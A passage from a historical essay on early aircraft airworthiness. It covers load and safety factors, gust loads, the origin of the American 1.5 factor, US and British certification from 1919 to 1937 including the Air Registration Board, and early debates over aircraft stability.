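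American aeroplanes were not necessarily weaker than German ones, despite the lower American safety factor, because the American rules assumed greater loads. For very heavy aircraft, the last German rules, from 1936, assumed a load factor of 2.0 and multiplied it by a safety factor of 1.8, giving 3.6. The post-war American rules assumed 2.5 and multiplied it by 1.5, giving 3.75. The difference was larger at a weight of two tonnes, where ordinary American aeroplanes had to be about 25% stronger than German ones.

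There was much more agreement on which conditions to check. *Strength Requirements Based on Flight Conditions*, a chapter of the British military rules, lists flight with the force of the air acting well forward and well back on the wings, a dive at the highest possible speed, a fast glide and inverted flight. It also lists upward and downward gusts, which the German wartime cases had left out.

### Gusts

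A pilot decides how hard to pull out of a dive but has little control over the load from a gust, at least while flying at cruising speed to keep to a timetable. *Stresses Produced in Airplane Wings by Gusts* (Kussner, 1931) explains that designers had not worried much about gusts before because the aeroplanes of 1914 mostly flew in fair weather and their top speed was usually less than twice their stalling speed, the lowest speed at which the wings can hold them up. By 1930 airliners were much faster and had to fly in bad weather too.

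Nobody knew how strong gusts were. In October 1929 the weather station at Tempelhof, in Berlin, told the DVL that vertical gusts in bad weather were very often 6 to 8 metres per second and in rare cases reached 12 to 13. The German naval observatory had made no exact measurements, but it estimated that gusts reached 15 to 20 in rare cases and thought 30 possible. Glider pilots supplied some of the best evidence. A pilot named Groenhoff was flying in cloud when the air pushed his glider down 140 metres in a few seconds and then up 170 metres, tearing the plywood where the wing joined the fuselage.

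Kussner and a colleague also measured the effect of gusts directly, using an optical instrument to record how far the wings of three types of aeroplane bent during 25 hours of flying. On a five-hour flight from Berlin to Friedrichshafen in a Messerschmitt M 24 on a sunny day, gusts moved the wing tips by up to 35 millimetres either side of their steady position, while the steady load of flight alone bent them by about 95 millimetres. They were surprised that the stresses in stormy weather were low.

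To use such records for other aeroplanes, engineers needed a formula. Ebner traces the simple version to Breguet and Devillers in 1923. It follows from the way a wing works. An aeroplane flying at speed V into an upward gust of speed U meets the air at an angle that is larger by about U/V radians. The lift coefficient, a measure of how much lift the wing produces at a given speed, rises by m × U/V, where m is the wing's extra lift coefficient per radian. Lift also depends on the air density ρ, the wing area S and the square of the speed, so the extra lift is ½ρV²S × m × U/V, or ½ρmSUV. Dividing by the weight W gives the extra load factor:

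Δn = K × ρmUV ÷ (2W/S)

Later rules added K, an "alleviation factor" usually less than 1, because lift does not change all at once when an aeroplane enters a gust.

Suppose an aeroplane weighs 100 kilograms for each square metre of wing, which is a force of 981 newtons. It flies at 60 metres per second through air with a density of 1.225 kilograms per cubic metre, and m is 4.5. A sudden upward gust of 10 metres per second adds 1.225 × 4.5 × 10 × 60 ÷ (2 × 981), or about 1.7, to the load factor. If K is 0.6, the increase is only about 1.0, which raises the load on the wings from the aeroplane's weight to about twice that. The same gust would add twice as much at double the speed, which is why gusts became a problem for designers as aeroplanes got faster.

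In 1930 and 1931 R. V. Rhode and E. Lundquist, of the American research agency NACA, used the formula in reverse. They flew an aeroplane with an accelerometer in rough air and calculated from each jolt the gust speed that would have caused it. Designers could then put these speeds into the formula for their own aeroplanes. The speeds were not quite true wind speeds, because they included any error in the formula, but this mattered less if designers used the same formula to convert them back into jolts.

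Germany added a gust case to its rules in 1930. An aeroplane flying level at full speed had to withstand a sudden upward or downward gust of 10 metres (about 33 feet) per second. This was more than Tempelhof's figure for ordinary bad weather but less than its rare maxima, so the safety factor had to cover the worst gusts. By the 1950s British and American rules required aeroplanes to withstand gusts of about 66 feet per second at low speed, 50 at cruising speed and 25 in a dive. Ebner calculates that the German requirement was about 10% below the cruising-speed one once the different alleviation and safety factors are included, although the gust itself was a third smaller.

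### The case for probabilities

A designer can assume that no pilot will pull out of a dive harder than some limit, but gusts have no such limit. An aeroplane that flies for long enough will eventually meet a stronger one than any on record. Ebner reports that in 1932 Kussner and K. Thalau proposed basing the required strength on the expected frequency of failure, calculated from measurements in flight. Under their proposal, a structure is safe if it has a very low probability of failing. *Development of the Rules Governing the Strength of Airplanes Part 3* (1933), from the English version of their history, criticises the term "factor of safety" and recommends replacing it with probabilities.

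A mail plane that flies through storms every day is more likely to meet an extreme gust than a sports plane that flies on sunny weekends. If the rules require the same factor for both, the mail plane is more likely to break up, and nobody can work out either plane's chance of breaking up from the factor alone.

The strength a wing needed depended on the rarest gusts, and short series of flights contained hardly any. Kussner plotted how often the wings bent by each amount and extended the curve beyond his records by assuming that it followed the normal distribution. Wings designed by this method would be too weak if extreme gusts were more common than that distribution predicts, and 25 hours of flying was too little to show whether they were. In the mid-1930s the DVL began recording accelerations on different aeroplanes and routes, and in 1938 H. W. Kaul published how often each load factor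 occurred over a given flying distance. A. G. Pugsley made similar proposals in Britain in 1939.

The rules nevertheless kept their fixed factors, and the German requirements of 1936 specified 1.8. An inspector could check a wing against a fixed factor with a single calculation or load test, whereas estimating a probability of failure took years of records. Regulators did not set numerical targets for failure rates until decades later.

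### Where the factor of 1.5 came from

The American factor of safety did not come from gust statistics either. *Factor of Safety* (Muller and Schmid, 1978) draws its history mainly from two engineers who helped write the rules, A. Epstein of the Army and F. R. Shanley of the civil authority. In the 1920s American rules specified only the load factor at which an aeroplane could break. Engineers generally assumed that pilots would use no more than half of it, which implied a factor of safety of 2.

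Pilots often used much of an aeroplane's design strength in manoeuvres. In 1924 James Doolittle pulled an Army fighter up sharply at 162.5 miles per hour and recorded a load factor of 7.8. The aeroplane was designed for a load factor of 8.5, so its factor of safety in that manoeuvre was about 1.09. The Army raised the design load factor for fighters to 12, but in 1930 tests a PW-9 fighter built to that standard reached 9, which left a factor of safety of 1.33.

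The 1930 tests also measured the load on the tail, which came to about two-thirds of the design load. One report assumed that the proper factor of safety was 2 and concluded that the design loads were too low. A second report assumed a factor of 1.5 and found that the design loads fitted the same measurements well. Each report had chosen its factor beforehand, so the measurements could not show which conclusion was right.

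Epstein and his colleagues were coming to favour a safety factor of 1.5 because aeroplanes were regularly flying at two-thirds of their breaking load, and sometimes more, without visible damage. The Army made 1.5 a general requirement in March 1934, and it entered the civil rules the same year. Epstein later said the figure originated in an opinion about what service flying was like.

This experience showed that structures could survive the loads pilots were putting on them, but Doolittle's flight had already made clear that pilots might exceed those loads. The Army considered designing for the highest load factors on record. With a margin of 1.5, that would have meant an ultimate load factor of 15.75, and the extra weight would have spoiled the aeroplane's performance, so the Army decided instead to restrict the loads pilots could put on the aeroplane.

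The limits were drawn on a chart of load factor against speed, an idea usually credited to Rhode. A line enclosed every combination of the two that the aeroplane was allowed to reach. This line eventually set the limit load, which the structure had to bear without significant permanent damage. Earlier engineers had only hoped that pilots would stay below a certain load, but the limit load was both a design requirement and an operating limit.

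Epstein denied some writers' explanation that 1.5 was chosen to match the ratio of breaking strength to yield strength in 24ST, an aluminium alloy then coming into use. The alloy in use when the Army chose the factor broke at 55,000 pounds per square inch and yielded at 32,000, which would have led to a factor of about 1.7. Shanley liked 1.5 because it let pilots use more of the strength an aeroplane already had. If the ultimate load factor is 6, a safety factor of 1.5 permits flight at load factors up to 4, while a safety factor of 2 permits only 3.

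Engineers still disagree about what the margin is for. When a senior Army engineer considered reducing it in 1939, he was told that it covered many uncertainties, including errors in stress analysis. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, say that it covers only loads above the limit, the extra bending these cause, and parts slightly thinner than the calculations assumed but still within tolerance. They exclude faulty analysis, poor design, variations in the material and mistakes in manufacture. Neither view can be checked against the original reasoning, because nobody arrived at 1.5 by adding up allowances as the DVL had done. The stricter view is probably safer, because the margin may not be enough if the analyst, the designer and the factory each count on it to cover their own mistakes.

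How to apply the factor of 1.5 was also open to argument. In the gust example, an upward gust raises the load factor from 1 to about 2, and multiplying by 1.5 gives an ultimate load factor of about 3. A downward gust of the same strength reduces the load factor from 1 to about 0, and multiplying that by 1.5 still gives about 0, which leaves no margin for a stronger gust. Ebner describes a proposal to multiply only the part of the load that comes from the gust. The wing would then have to withstand ultimate load factors of about 2.5 upwards and 0.5 downwards, instead of 3 and 0.

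### Part 04 of the Civil Air Regulations

In 1938 Part 04 of the Civil Air Regulations replaced the earlier American civil requirements. Part 04 was binding, and the government published an accompanying manual to explain the requirements and suggest ways of meeting them. The Civil Aeronautics Administration's *Civil Aeronautics Manual 04* (1945) prints the code together with this advice and states that the advice is not mandatory. Applicants could use another method if they could show that it met the requirement.

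According to the Bureau of Air Commerce's *Air Commerce Manual 04 Airplane Airworthiness* (1938), the Bureau had no power to waive a requirement. But an applicant did not have to follow one to the letter if the aeroplane was so unconventional that the requirement did not apply, or if the applicant could prove that the design achieved the requirement's purpose in another way. A builder seeking approval for a single aeroplane could submit reports of successful strength tests instead of a strength analysis.

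The manual gives a sample timetable for a large project. The company first writes to the Bureau in July 1937 and discusses any unusual features in August. It submits its load calculations in February 1938 and its reports on the wings in May. The timetable ends in October with tests of the controls and drop tests, which check the landing gear. The Bureau would see the assumptions about load three months before the wing calculations that depended on them.

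An aeroplane that failed some requirements could still get a restricted certificate if operating limits made up for the weakness. For example, one that needed a long take-off run might have to use larger airfields, and one whose wings were too weak for gusts at its full weight might have to fly more slowly, since the gust formula gives a lower load at lower speed. Crop dusters could carry 10% more than the normal maximum weight, partly because they would have dropped the load before landing. But no operating limit could make up for an unapproved engine or for wings that could not bear the minimum manoeuvring loads.

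The rules also controlled changes to a design. The type certificate included a sealed list of drawings, so the approval applied to a particular set of documents. When a company revised a drawing, it had to describe each change and submit it for approval. For a new model that differed only slightly from an approved one, the company could refer to the old list and add the drawings that differed. A major revision needed a complete new list, but the company did not have to resubmit unchanged drawings. For a civil version of an approved Army or Navy aeroplane, the applicant similarly explained the differences and supplied evidence for those that affected the main structure.

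Rules also covered changes made during the official inspection. According to the *Civil Aeronautics Manual*, the manufacturer had to send technical data on every structural change except obviously minor ones, test the changes if necessary, and get approval before the inspection continued. Orville Wright, by contrast, had been free to fit longer propellers between flights at Fort Myer in 1908.

Much of the code was based on how earlier aeroplanes had behaved. *A load factor formula*, an American paper on wing strength, calls experience the ultimate test and checks its formula against aeroplanes whose wings had failed in flight. The formula required more strength than the designer had provided in every one of these aeroplanes, yet most of the well-known service types met it. If an aeroplane that met the formula ever broke up, the formula would have to change. This is a sensible way to keep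 a rule up to date, but the rule is corrected only after an aeroplane has failed, and it is little guide to aeroplanes unlike those it was checked against.

In its 1938 manual, the Bureau warned that the requirements came largely from experience with aeroplanes weighing less than 30,000 pounds, and that they "cannot logically be extended to aircraft of considerably greater size". It classed very large aeroplanes as unconventional, even if their design was otherwise ordinary, and added an appendix on how the requirements for them were likely to develop.

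The Germans had already been misled by extending a strength requirement from one class of aeroplane to another. In 1916 they required fighters' rudders to withstand 200 kilograms per square metre, a figure based on damage that fighters had suffered in flight. They had less experience with heavier aeroplanes, so they reasoned that greater inertia would put more load on the tail, and set the figure for those at 300. The assumption proved wrong, and they had to reduce the required loads considerably for their largest aircraft.

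## Who issued the first certificates, 1919 to 1937

An army could refuse to buy an aeroplane that failed its strength rules, but few passengers or private buyers could follow a stress analysis or recognise a badly made wing. Somebody had to check civil aeroplanes for them, and the check would achieve little if owners could fly without it. In some countries, governments did this work. In the United States, a testing company tried it first on behalf of insurers, and in 1937 Britain handed part of it to a board that the aviation industry largely appointed.

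### The Paris Convention and the British certificate

The Allied powers drafted a treaty on air navigation at the Paris Peace Conference and signed it on 13 October 1919. The U.S. Senate's *International Air Navigation* (1919) prints the text as it stood a month earlier. Any aircraft flying between member states had to carry a certificate of airworthiness issued or accepted by the state that had registered it. The other members had to recognise the certificate, and their officials could inspect it whenever the aircraft landed or departed.

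The treaty's conditions for the certificate filled less than a page. The design had to meet minimum safety requirements. One aircraft of each type had to demonstrate its flying qualities in trials, but later aircraft of the same design did not. An authority had to approve the materials and workmanship of every aircraft, and each needed suitable instruments. The treaty already separated approval of a design from approval of an individual aircraft. It gave no figures for strength or any other requirement. An international commission was to set the minimum requirements later, and until then each state would set its own.

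Member states had therefore agreed to accept one another's certificates before they agreed on what a certificate should prove, so a state with lax rules got the same recognition as one with strict rules. The commission, CINA, eventually set minimum safety factors. Wonders of World Aviation, a popular British account from soon after 1937, describes CINA's requirements as similar to Britain's but not always as strict. The British authorities sent somebody to inspect the foreign factory before they accepted certificates for imported aeroplanes, except those from the United States, Italy and Germany, with which Britain had separate agreements.

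Britain passed the Air Navigation Act in 1920 to carry out the convention. By the late 1930s nobody could fly an aeroplane in Britain unless it had a certificate, except to test it for one. A private builder first sent drawings to the Air Ministry, which considered them only if he seemed competent. If the design departed from the fixed standards, he had to show that it was sound, usually with wind-tunnel tests at his own expense. He could not start building any part until the Ministry had approved the plans for it, and any part he bought from another firm needed an inspector's stamp. Government pilots then flew the finished machine at Martlesham Heath in Suffolk, and if it crashed during the trials, he had to begin again.

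An established manufacturer went through much the same process for the first aeroplane of a new design, which the Ministry called the "type aircraft". Later aeroplanes of the same design, called "subsequent aircraft", needed only a flight by the firm's own test pilot, his report and an inspector's acceptance. The Ministry kept a list of approved firms and stationed inspectors permanently in their factories. Even a maker of split pins had to be on the list. Inspectors checked a few rivets at random from each batch and could reject the whole batch for one flaw.

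### Underwriters' Laboratories

The United States signed the Paris Convention but never ratified it, and before 1926 no federal law covered the airworthiness of civil aircraft. Some states regulated aviation themselves. Since 1911, Connecticut had required owners to register their aircraft and pilots to hold licences. But a state's law applied only within its borders, and an aeroplane could cross several states in a day.

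Insurers felt the lack of rules early because they had to price risks they could not measure. They usually asked pilots for a written statement of their experience, but many pilots exaggerated their hours and left out their accidents. In July 1920 the National Aircraft Underwriters Association turned to Underwriters' Laboratories (UL), a testing company that had already helped to classify the risks of motor cars. According to UL's *Safety Takes Flight*, from July 1921 the association's members would insure an aircraft against fire, theft, collision, stranding or sinking only if UL had registered it.

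UL registered pilots as well as aircraft. A pilot had to give a full history of his flying and accidents, pass a medical examination and name two referees in the aviation business. Major Rudolph Schroeder, who ran the scheme and had been a chief test pilot for the Army, wrote to the referees himself. The registration lasted a year, and UL suspended it at once after a crash. Registering an aircraft was much easier. The owner paid $5, stated who had made the aircraft and who flew it, and supplied figures such as its weight, wingspan and speed. UL did not inspect the aircraft, and the registration lasted for the aircraft's life.

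In 1922 UL added an airworthiness certificate, which did involve an inspection. An engineer examined the aircraft and filled in a 17-page report on its parts. The applicant's pilot then flew it and noted the speed, oil pressure and water temperature, while the engineer stayed on the ground for his own safety. The certificate lasted 12 months. UL issued one for a flying boat that the Loening company had built for the millionaire Vincent Astor, less than two months after the company's first letter.

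Schroeder recruited 33 inspectors around the country, but between 1922 and 1925 they certified only 11 aircraft. UL also registered 44 aircraft and 47 of the estimated 1,200 civil pilots then in the United States, or about 4%.

The scheme was weak because owners who did without insurance could ignore it. Even those who wanted insurance had little reason to seek the airworthiness certificate, since the insurers' agreement required only registration. UL's tests, however good, could not keep a dangerous aeroplane on the ground if its owner had never applied. Like the Larkhill trials, they also revealed little about how much load the wings could bear.

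According to UL, it was becoming clear by 1923 that the federal government would have to take over. The industry also needed airports, marked routes and enforceable traffic rules, which no insurer could supply. Schroeder left in April 1925, and the aviation department closed that year.

### Why the industry asked for a federal law

Companies with a commercial interest in air transport pressed for federal safety standards, according to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*. Another FAA history reports that their leaders believed the aeroplane could not reach its full commercial potential without federal action. A careful manufacturer probably lost customers whenever someone else's badly built machine crashed, and had no way to prove to a stranger that its own was better. A government certificate would help it prove this and get insurance.

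President Coolidge supported the recommendations of a board chaired by Dwight Morrow and sent them to Congress. The historian Nick Komons, quoted in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Calvin Coolidge (1923-1929)*, thought the resulting law owed a great deal to Coolidge's political skill. Coolidge was the last president never to have flown in an aeroplane, according to Downs in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*. The FAA calls MacCracken, a lawyer who had trained as a military pilot, the law's main architect. He became the first head of the Aeronautics Branch, the new Department of Commerce office that would administer the law.

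The U.S. Congress' *Air Commerce Act of 1926* (1926), which Coolidge signed on 20 May 1926, was meant "to encourage and regulate" commercial flying. It first required the Secretary of Commerce to foster air commerce by setting up marked airways, supporting research and encouraging cities to build airports. He could build and run beacons and other aids to navigation, but not airports. In return, operators accepted certificates for aircraft and pilots, traffic rules and public reports on the causes of accidents. This bargain made regulation easier to accept, but it also made one official responsible for both promoting the industry and refusing it permission to fly.

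The Act left the content of the airworthiness rules almost entirely to the Secretary. He could demand full details of an aircraft's design, the calculations behind it, and the materials and methods used to build it. He could also accept reports from qualified people employed by the manufacturer or the owner, so American law allowed delegated certification from the start. He could later change an aircraft's rating if new information came in.

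An applicant whom the Secretary refused had 20 days to ask for a public hearing. The Secretary then had to arrange the hearing within 20 days and decide within 10 days of its end. If he missed these deadlines, the refusal was invalid.

The law did not cover all flying. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Air Commerce Regulations* (1927) required a licence for an aircraft if it carried passengers or goods for payment between states, or if a business flew it from one state to another for use there. A flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco counted if it was one stage of a journey to Seattle, but not if the journey began and ended in California. Private owners flying for pleasure did not need a licence even when they crossed state lines, although they had to display an identification number. For a pilot who sold short rides and never left his state, any licensing rules therefore still came from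 the state.

### How a manufacturer obtained a type certificate

The first regulations took effect on 31 December 1926. They defined "airworthy" as "a condition meeting the minimum requirements of this chapter". An aircraft could therefore be airworthy under this definition and still have a fault that nobody had thought to write a requirement for.

A manufacturer who intended to build a number of identical aeroplanes could apply for a type certificate. The application, made under oath, had to include:

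- drawings of the aeroplane from three sides, with its dimensions and a diagram showing how it balanced under different loads;
- a description of the engine and how it was installed;
- a description of the wings, fuselage, landing gear and tail, with drawings of the main structural parts;
- a stress analysis signed by the engineer responsible.

The government promised to keep all of this confidential. Its engineers checked the design against the rules, which set minimum load factors for five classes of weight. They also applied two formulas as a rough test of performance. If W is the aeroplane's loaded weight in pounds, P its horsepower and S its wing area in square feet, it had to satisfy both:

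(W ÷ P) × (W ÷ S) ≤ 200

(W ÷ P) + (W ÷ S) ≤ 30

An aeroplane with a lot of weight per horsepower climbs poorly, and one with a lot of weight per square foot of wing has to take off and land fast. Suppose an aeroplane weighs 3,000 pounds and has 300 square feet of wing. With a 200-horsepower engine, the two ratios are 15 and 10, so their product is 150 and their sum is 25, and it passes. With 120 horsepower, the first ratio rises to 25, so the product is 250 and the sum is 35, and it fails on both. The manufacturer could still get the design approved by showing in flight that the aeroplane, fully loaded, could take off within 1,000 feet, climb 250 feet in the first minute and stop within 1,000 feet of touching down.

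If the design was satisfactory, an inspector compared a finished aeroplane with the drawings. The aeroplane then had to fly for half an hour with a full load to show that it was stable. It also had to make five figures of eight in a row around two pylons 1,500 feet apart, at 800 feet, without gaining or losing more than 200 feet. Aeroplanes of up to 4,500 pounds had to keep their turns within a radius of 500 feet. The applicant supplied the pilot, but the inspector could take over for any part of the test.

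These flights put very little load on the wings. In a level turn of radius r at speed v, the load factor is √(1 + (v²/gr)²), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 80 miles per hour and a radius of 500 feet, the load factor is about 1.3. The rules required the wings of an aeroplane in this weight range to withstand a load factor of about 6. The evidence for this strength was the stress analysis, which the regulations did not require the manufacturer to confirm by loading a wing with sand. The engineer's signature was therefore very important, because it identified the person the government could ask if the figures turned out to be wrong.

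Once it had the certificate, the manufacturer could build as many copies as it liked. Every three months it had to send the Secretary a sworn statement of how many it had built and that none differed from the approved design. The Secretary had to approve any changes. The manufacturer could also give each buyer a sworn statement that the aeroplane matched the approved one. The buyer's aeroplane then needed only an inspection for similarity and the half-hour flight to receive its own licence, which lasted a year.

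The owner had to post the licence where passengers could see it and show it to any passenger who asked. An owner who fitted an unapproved type of engine, or rebuilt the structure and flew without a new rating, could lose the licence. Every propeller also had to have an approved design.

Type certificates were optional, but for an aeroplane built after 1 July 1927 without one, the licence application had to include the same drawings, descriptions and signed stress analysis, and the aeroplane had to pass both flight tests. A firm that built 20 aeroplanes this way had to go through the full procedure 20 times. An aeroplane built before that date needed only an inspector's judgement that its design, materials and workmanship were sound, followed by the figures of eight. The government could not have asked for stress analyses of aeroplanes whose makers had gone out of business or had never done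 the calculations.

### The first year of type certificates

The Aeronautics Branch began inspecting aeroplanes before it had any regulations to apply. On 7 December 1926 one of its inspectors, Ralph Lockwood, tested a Stinson Detroiter that was about to go to a Canadian airline. The regulations came out three weeks later. Owners, pilots and mechanics had until 1 March 1927 to apply for licences, but the Branch extended the deadline to 1 May. Those who applied in time could carry on as before until July. The fine for not applying was $500.

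Buhl, a small manufacturer, applied for a type certificate for its Airster on 31 January 1927 and received it on 29 March, 57 days later. The Airster was a biplane with a 200-horsepower engine and open cockpits for a pilot and two passengers. Buhl advertised it for crop dusting, aerial photography and freight. *The First Federal Aircraft Type Certificate* records that John Hosch signed the certificate for the government. Hosch had graduated in engineering less than two years before. The month after he signed, he died following an aeroplane accident on duty.

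The Branch had too little money and too few staff to examine applications quickly, so in October 1927 it published a handbook of detailed engineering standards to simplify the work. Manufacturers still sent in their blueprints and data, but both sides now knew what the data had to show. If the papers met the standards, an inspector visited the factory to check that it was following the approved design. A company pilot made the first test flight, and a federal inspector flew the aeroplane afterwards.

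Writing detailed standards was probably the easiest way for a small staff to do more work, since an engineer can check a calculation against a published figure much faster than he can judge a novel argument. It also made the rule book longer. In the first regulations, the whole chapter on licensing aircraft was 17 small pages. By January 1932 the airworthiness requirements alone filled a separate bulletin of 99 pages, according to the catalogue entry for the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Airworthiness requirements of Air commerce regulations for aircraft* (1931).

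The Branch issued 21 type certificates in 1927. Douglas received four of them, and Buhl, Alexander, Fairchild and Waco received two each. Nine other manufacturers, including Boeing, Fokker, Stinson and Pitcairn, received one each.

### Effects on accidents and small manufacturers

The list of certificates shows that small companies could get through the process, even in its slow first year, but not how many firms gave up, failed or never applied. The procedure favoured firms that built in quantity, because a stress analysis cost about the same for one aeroplane as for a hundred. Buhl made only a few Airsters, its first certified model, although the Aeronautics Branch bought two for its inspectors.

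British fees were also higher for the first aeroplane of a type. The manufacturer of the Tiger Moth, a small training biplane, paid £60 to certify the first one, and the certificate for each later aeroplane of a certified type cost five guineas (£5.25). A firm that built a hundred aeroplanes of one type that size therefore paid an average of less than £6 each, while a firm that built only one paid £60. The fee was probably a small part of the total cost of certification, since the builder also had to pay for drawings, calculations and any wind-tunnel tests.

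The effect on accidents is much harder to establish, because federal accident records in the United States began with the same law that created the certificates. The Act required the Secretary to record and publish the causes of civil accidents, and the regulations required owners of licensed aircraft to report accidents. Before then, nobody had to report crashes to the federal government, so there is no reliable earlier data for comparison.

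Any of several other changes made at the same time could also have prevented accidents. A transport pilot now needed 200 hours of solo flying, and doctors appointed by the Branch examined applicants for pilots' licences. A manufacturer had to run any new type of engine for 50 hours on a test bench, including at least five at full throttle. The Branch lit its first airway beacon on the day Lockwood tested the Stinson. It finished lighting the route across the continent in January 1929, and by June radio beacons marked a continuous course from Omaha to New York.

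Comparing the crash rates of licensed and unlicensed aeroplanes would not show whether licensing made them safer either. The regulations barred transport pilots from carrying paying passengers or goods in unlicensed aeroplanes, so the most experienced commercial pilots would mostly have flown licensed ones. Even if licensed aeroplanes crashed less often, their pilots' experience might be the reason.

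Wonders of World Aviation gives British certificates much of the credit for the reliability of engines in the 1930s, but does not compare them with engines that had no certificate. One of its examples is better evidence, because it links a particular fault to a particular remedy. A wooden propeller failed on one type of engine, and the Air Ministry attributed the failure to a loose fit between the propeller and its hub. The ministry grounded every aeroplane with that engine until the owners had made certain changes, including lengthening the thread on the six hub bolts from half an inch to three-quarters and locking the nuts with a different kind of washer.

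The drawings and tests had not revealed this fault, so the original certificate did not prevent the failure. But the Ministry kept a file on every registered aeroplane, so it could find the owners, and it could make them act because they needed its certificate to fly. UL could have written only to the owners of the 44 aircraft on its register. On this evidence, certification was more useful for spreading the lessons of a failure than for predicting it.

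### The Air Registration Board

By the 1930s some British pilots and manufacturers thought the Air Ministry checked too much. In 1933 the Secretary of State for Air appointed a committee under Lord Gorell to consider whether the government could relax its control of private flying, according to *Private Flying in Great Britain* (1934). In 1934 the committee recommended that the Ministry hand control of airworthiness for all civil aircraft to an independent Air Registration Board.

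The model for the new board was Lloyd's Register, a private body of shipowners, shipbuilders and insurers that inspected merchant ships. A ship could not get insurance without its certificate. Lloyd's Register and a similar body, the British Corporation Register, already had a joint committee for private aeroplanes, which the Gorell Committee wanted to turn into the new board. The Gorell Committee also saw insurance as a partial substitute for inspection. When an MP complained in 1935 that private owners still had to renew their certificates every year at considerable expense, the Under-Secretary for Air, Sir Philip Sassoon, replied that the committee's recommendation on this depended on compulsory third-party insurance (Hansard (1935)).

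The government accepted part of the plan. It kept the larger passenger aircraft under the Air Ministry and asked the aviation industry to propose a scheme for the rest. The manufacturer Frederick Handley Page chaired the committee that wrote the scheme. Parliament debated the necessary clause of the Air Navigation Bill in 1936. The debate, recorded in Hansard as *Clause 2 delegation of certain functions*, was mostly about whether an industry should inspect itself.

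Harold Balfour, an MP who had sat on the Gorell Committee, compared a small aeroplane to a private motor car, which manufacturers could design and build without government inspectors. He thought officials would stifle invention in a new industry. George Benson, an opposition member, answered that even the Mines Department had never let coal owners inspect their own mines. Frederick Montague, another opponent, said the board itself would hinder invention, because the manufacturers on it would have money in the usual kinds of aeroplane and would be prejudiced against new ones.

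The government's best reply came from David Maxwell Fyfe, a lawyer on its side, who pointed out that the insurers had to pay for crashes, so they wanted sound aeroplanes even if they cared only about money. D. N. Pritt, a lawyer on the other side, thought the manufacturers and operators would soon make the insurers docile. He added that this balance of interests left out "the passengers, the public and the workers".

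Maxwell Fyfe was right about what insurers want in general, but an insurer can also protect itself by charging more for a risky aeroplane. Its interest matches the passenger's only if unsafe aeroplanes cost it more than it can recover in premiums. Stafford Cripps objected that MPs could question a minister about a bad decision, but not a private company. The bill let the minister revoke the arrangement, as the Solicitor-General had told an MP earlier in the debate who feared that the transfer was permanent. This gave Parliament some control over whether the board kept its powers, but not over any particular aeroplane.

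The opposition lost the main vote by 234 to 122 but won seats on the Board for an experienced pilot and a representative of the public. Sassoon at first refused to let the minister choose the public's representative. He must have given way later, because The National Archives' *Records of the Air Registration Board* lists both members as appointed by the Secretary of State.

| Members | Number | Who appointed them |
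|---|---|---|
| Aircraft operators | 4 | Their trade |
| Aircraft constructors | 4 | Their trade |
| Insurers | 4 | Their trade |
| Independent members | 4 | The Board |
| Professional pilot | 1 | Secretary of State |
| Representative of the public | 1 | Secretary of State |

The constructors and operators together had 8 of the 18 seats, so they needed at least two more votes for a majority. That was some protection against the "ring" of manufacturers that one MP had predicted. But the three trades held 12 seats and could control the choice of the four independents, and the minister chose only two members.

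The Board became a company in February 1937 and started work on 1 April under Sir Maurice Denny. It became responsible for overseeing the design, construction and maintenance of civil aircraft carrying fewer than ten passengers, as the Greymouth Evening Star reported that February. The government planned to give it up to £12,000 a year for five years. The Air Ministry remained responsible for investigating accidents, so the Board would not investigate crashes of aircraft it had approved.

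The Board's formal power was to recommend to the Secretary of State which certificates to grant or renew, according to *Extract from A Wrack Behind* (1999). *Wonders of World Aviation* describes full responsibility for granting them as rapidly passing to the Board. It may have looked that way from a factory, where the Board's representatives now did the inspecting.

The government had expected to give the Board more duties as it gained experience. By early 1938 the Board could recommend changes to the airworthiness requirements and had begun to examine prototype designs, according to *Lord Kings Norton and the Air Registration Board, Part 2* (1999). The Air Ministry cautiously limited the Board to prototypes under 10,000 pounds.

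The British insurers had a much stronger position than the American insurers of 1921, because the Board's recommendations led to a certificate that the law required. The American insurers could refuse to insure an aeroplane but could not stop it flying. The British arrangement lasted until the early 1970s, when Parliament created a single Civil Aviation Authority to regulate the economic, operational and technical sides of flying, and the Authority took over the Board's work.

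## Turning pilots' opinions into measurable requirements, 1918 to 1943

Officials who issued the first certificates could check a wing's strength against a figure in the rules, but they had few figures for how an aeroplane handled. The US Army's specification of 1907 required "perfect control", and the American regulations of 1926 required a half-hour flight to show that the aeroplane was stable. In both cases, the people at the trial had to decide what was good enough.

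An aeroplane is inherently stable if it returns to steady flight after a gust without the pilot touching the controls. By the First World War engineers could measure this in a wind tunnel, but they did not know how much stability pilots needed, and pilots disagreed about whether they wanted any. Extra stability makes an aeroplane harder to manoeuvre, because the forces that return it to steady flight also oppose the pilot.

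Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian, learned as a graduate student in the late 1930s that a proper aeroplane had to be stable, and his professors saw no need to explain why. In *How Did It Become Obvious That An Airplane Should Be Inherently Stable?*, published in Invention & Technology, he traces how engineers came to take this rule for granted.

### Chauffeurs and airmen

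European experimenters of the nineteenth century worked mostly with unpiloted models, which soon crash unless they are stable. These experimenters assumed that a piloted machine would need the same stability and imagined the pilot steering it like a car with wings. The historian Charles Gibbs-Smith called them "chauffeurs", in contrast to "airmen" such as Otto Lilienthal and the Wright brothers, who taught themselves to fly on gliders and cared mainly about control. The Wrights' 1903 aeroplane was unstable in pitch and sideways. The sideways instability was probably deliberate, since the brothers knew bicycles well, but the instability in pitch seems to have been an accident.

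Theory did not settle how stable an aeroplane should be. In 1911 G. H. Bryan, a British mathematician, published a full analysis of how an aeroplane responds to a disturbance, but it was too difficult for most designers to use. Researchers at Britain's National Physical Laboratory and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used it to guide wind-tunnel tests, and found that two popular designs were unstable over part of their speed range. The tests measured how stable a design was, but designers also needed to know how much stability to aim for. Two of the British researchers reported a general view that an aeroplane should be "stable, but not too stable", which was too vague to be much help in choosing the size of a tail.

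Jerome Hunsaker, who reported the MIT results in 1916, recommended stability but admitted that accomplished pilots almost universally disliked it, and he thought their objection had some merit. French monoplane pilots had once demanded aeroplanes with no stability in pitch, because they found that stable ones moved too violently in gusty air.

Several successful aeroplanes of the First World War were unstable, including the British Sopwith Camel and the American Curtiss "Jenny", on which thousands of pilots learned to fly. Brian Lecomber, who flew a Camel in 1978, reported that it felt horribly wrong at first, but then seemed not so much difficult as "merely different".

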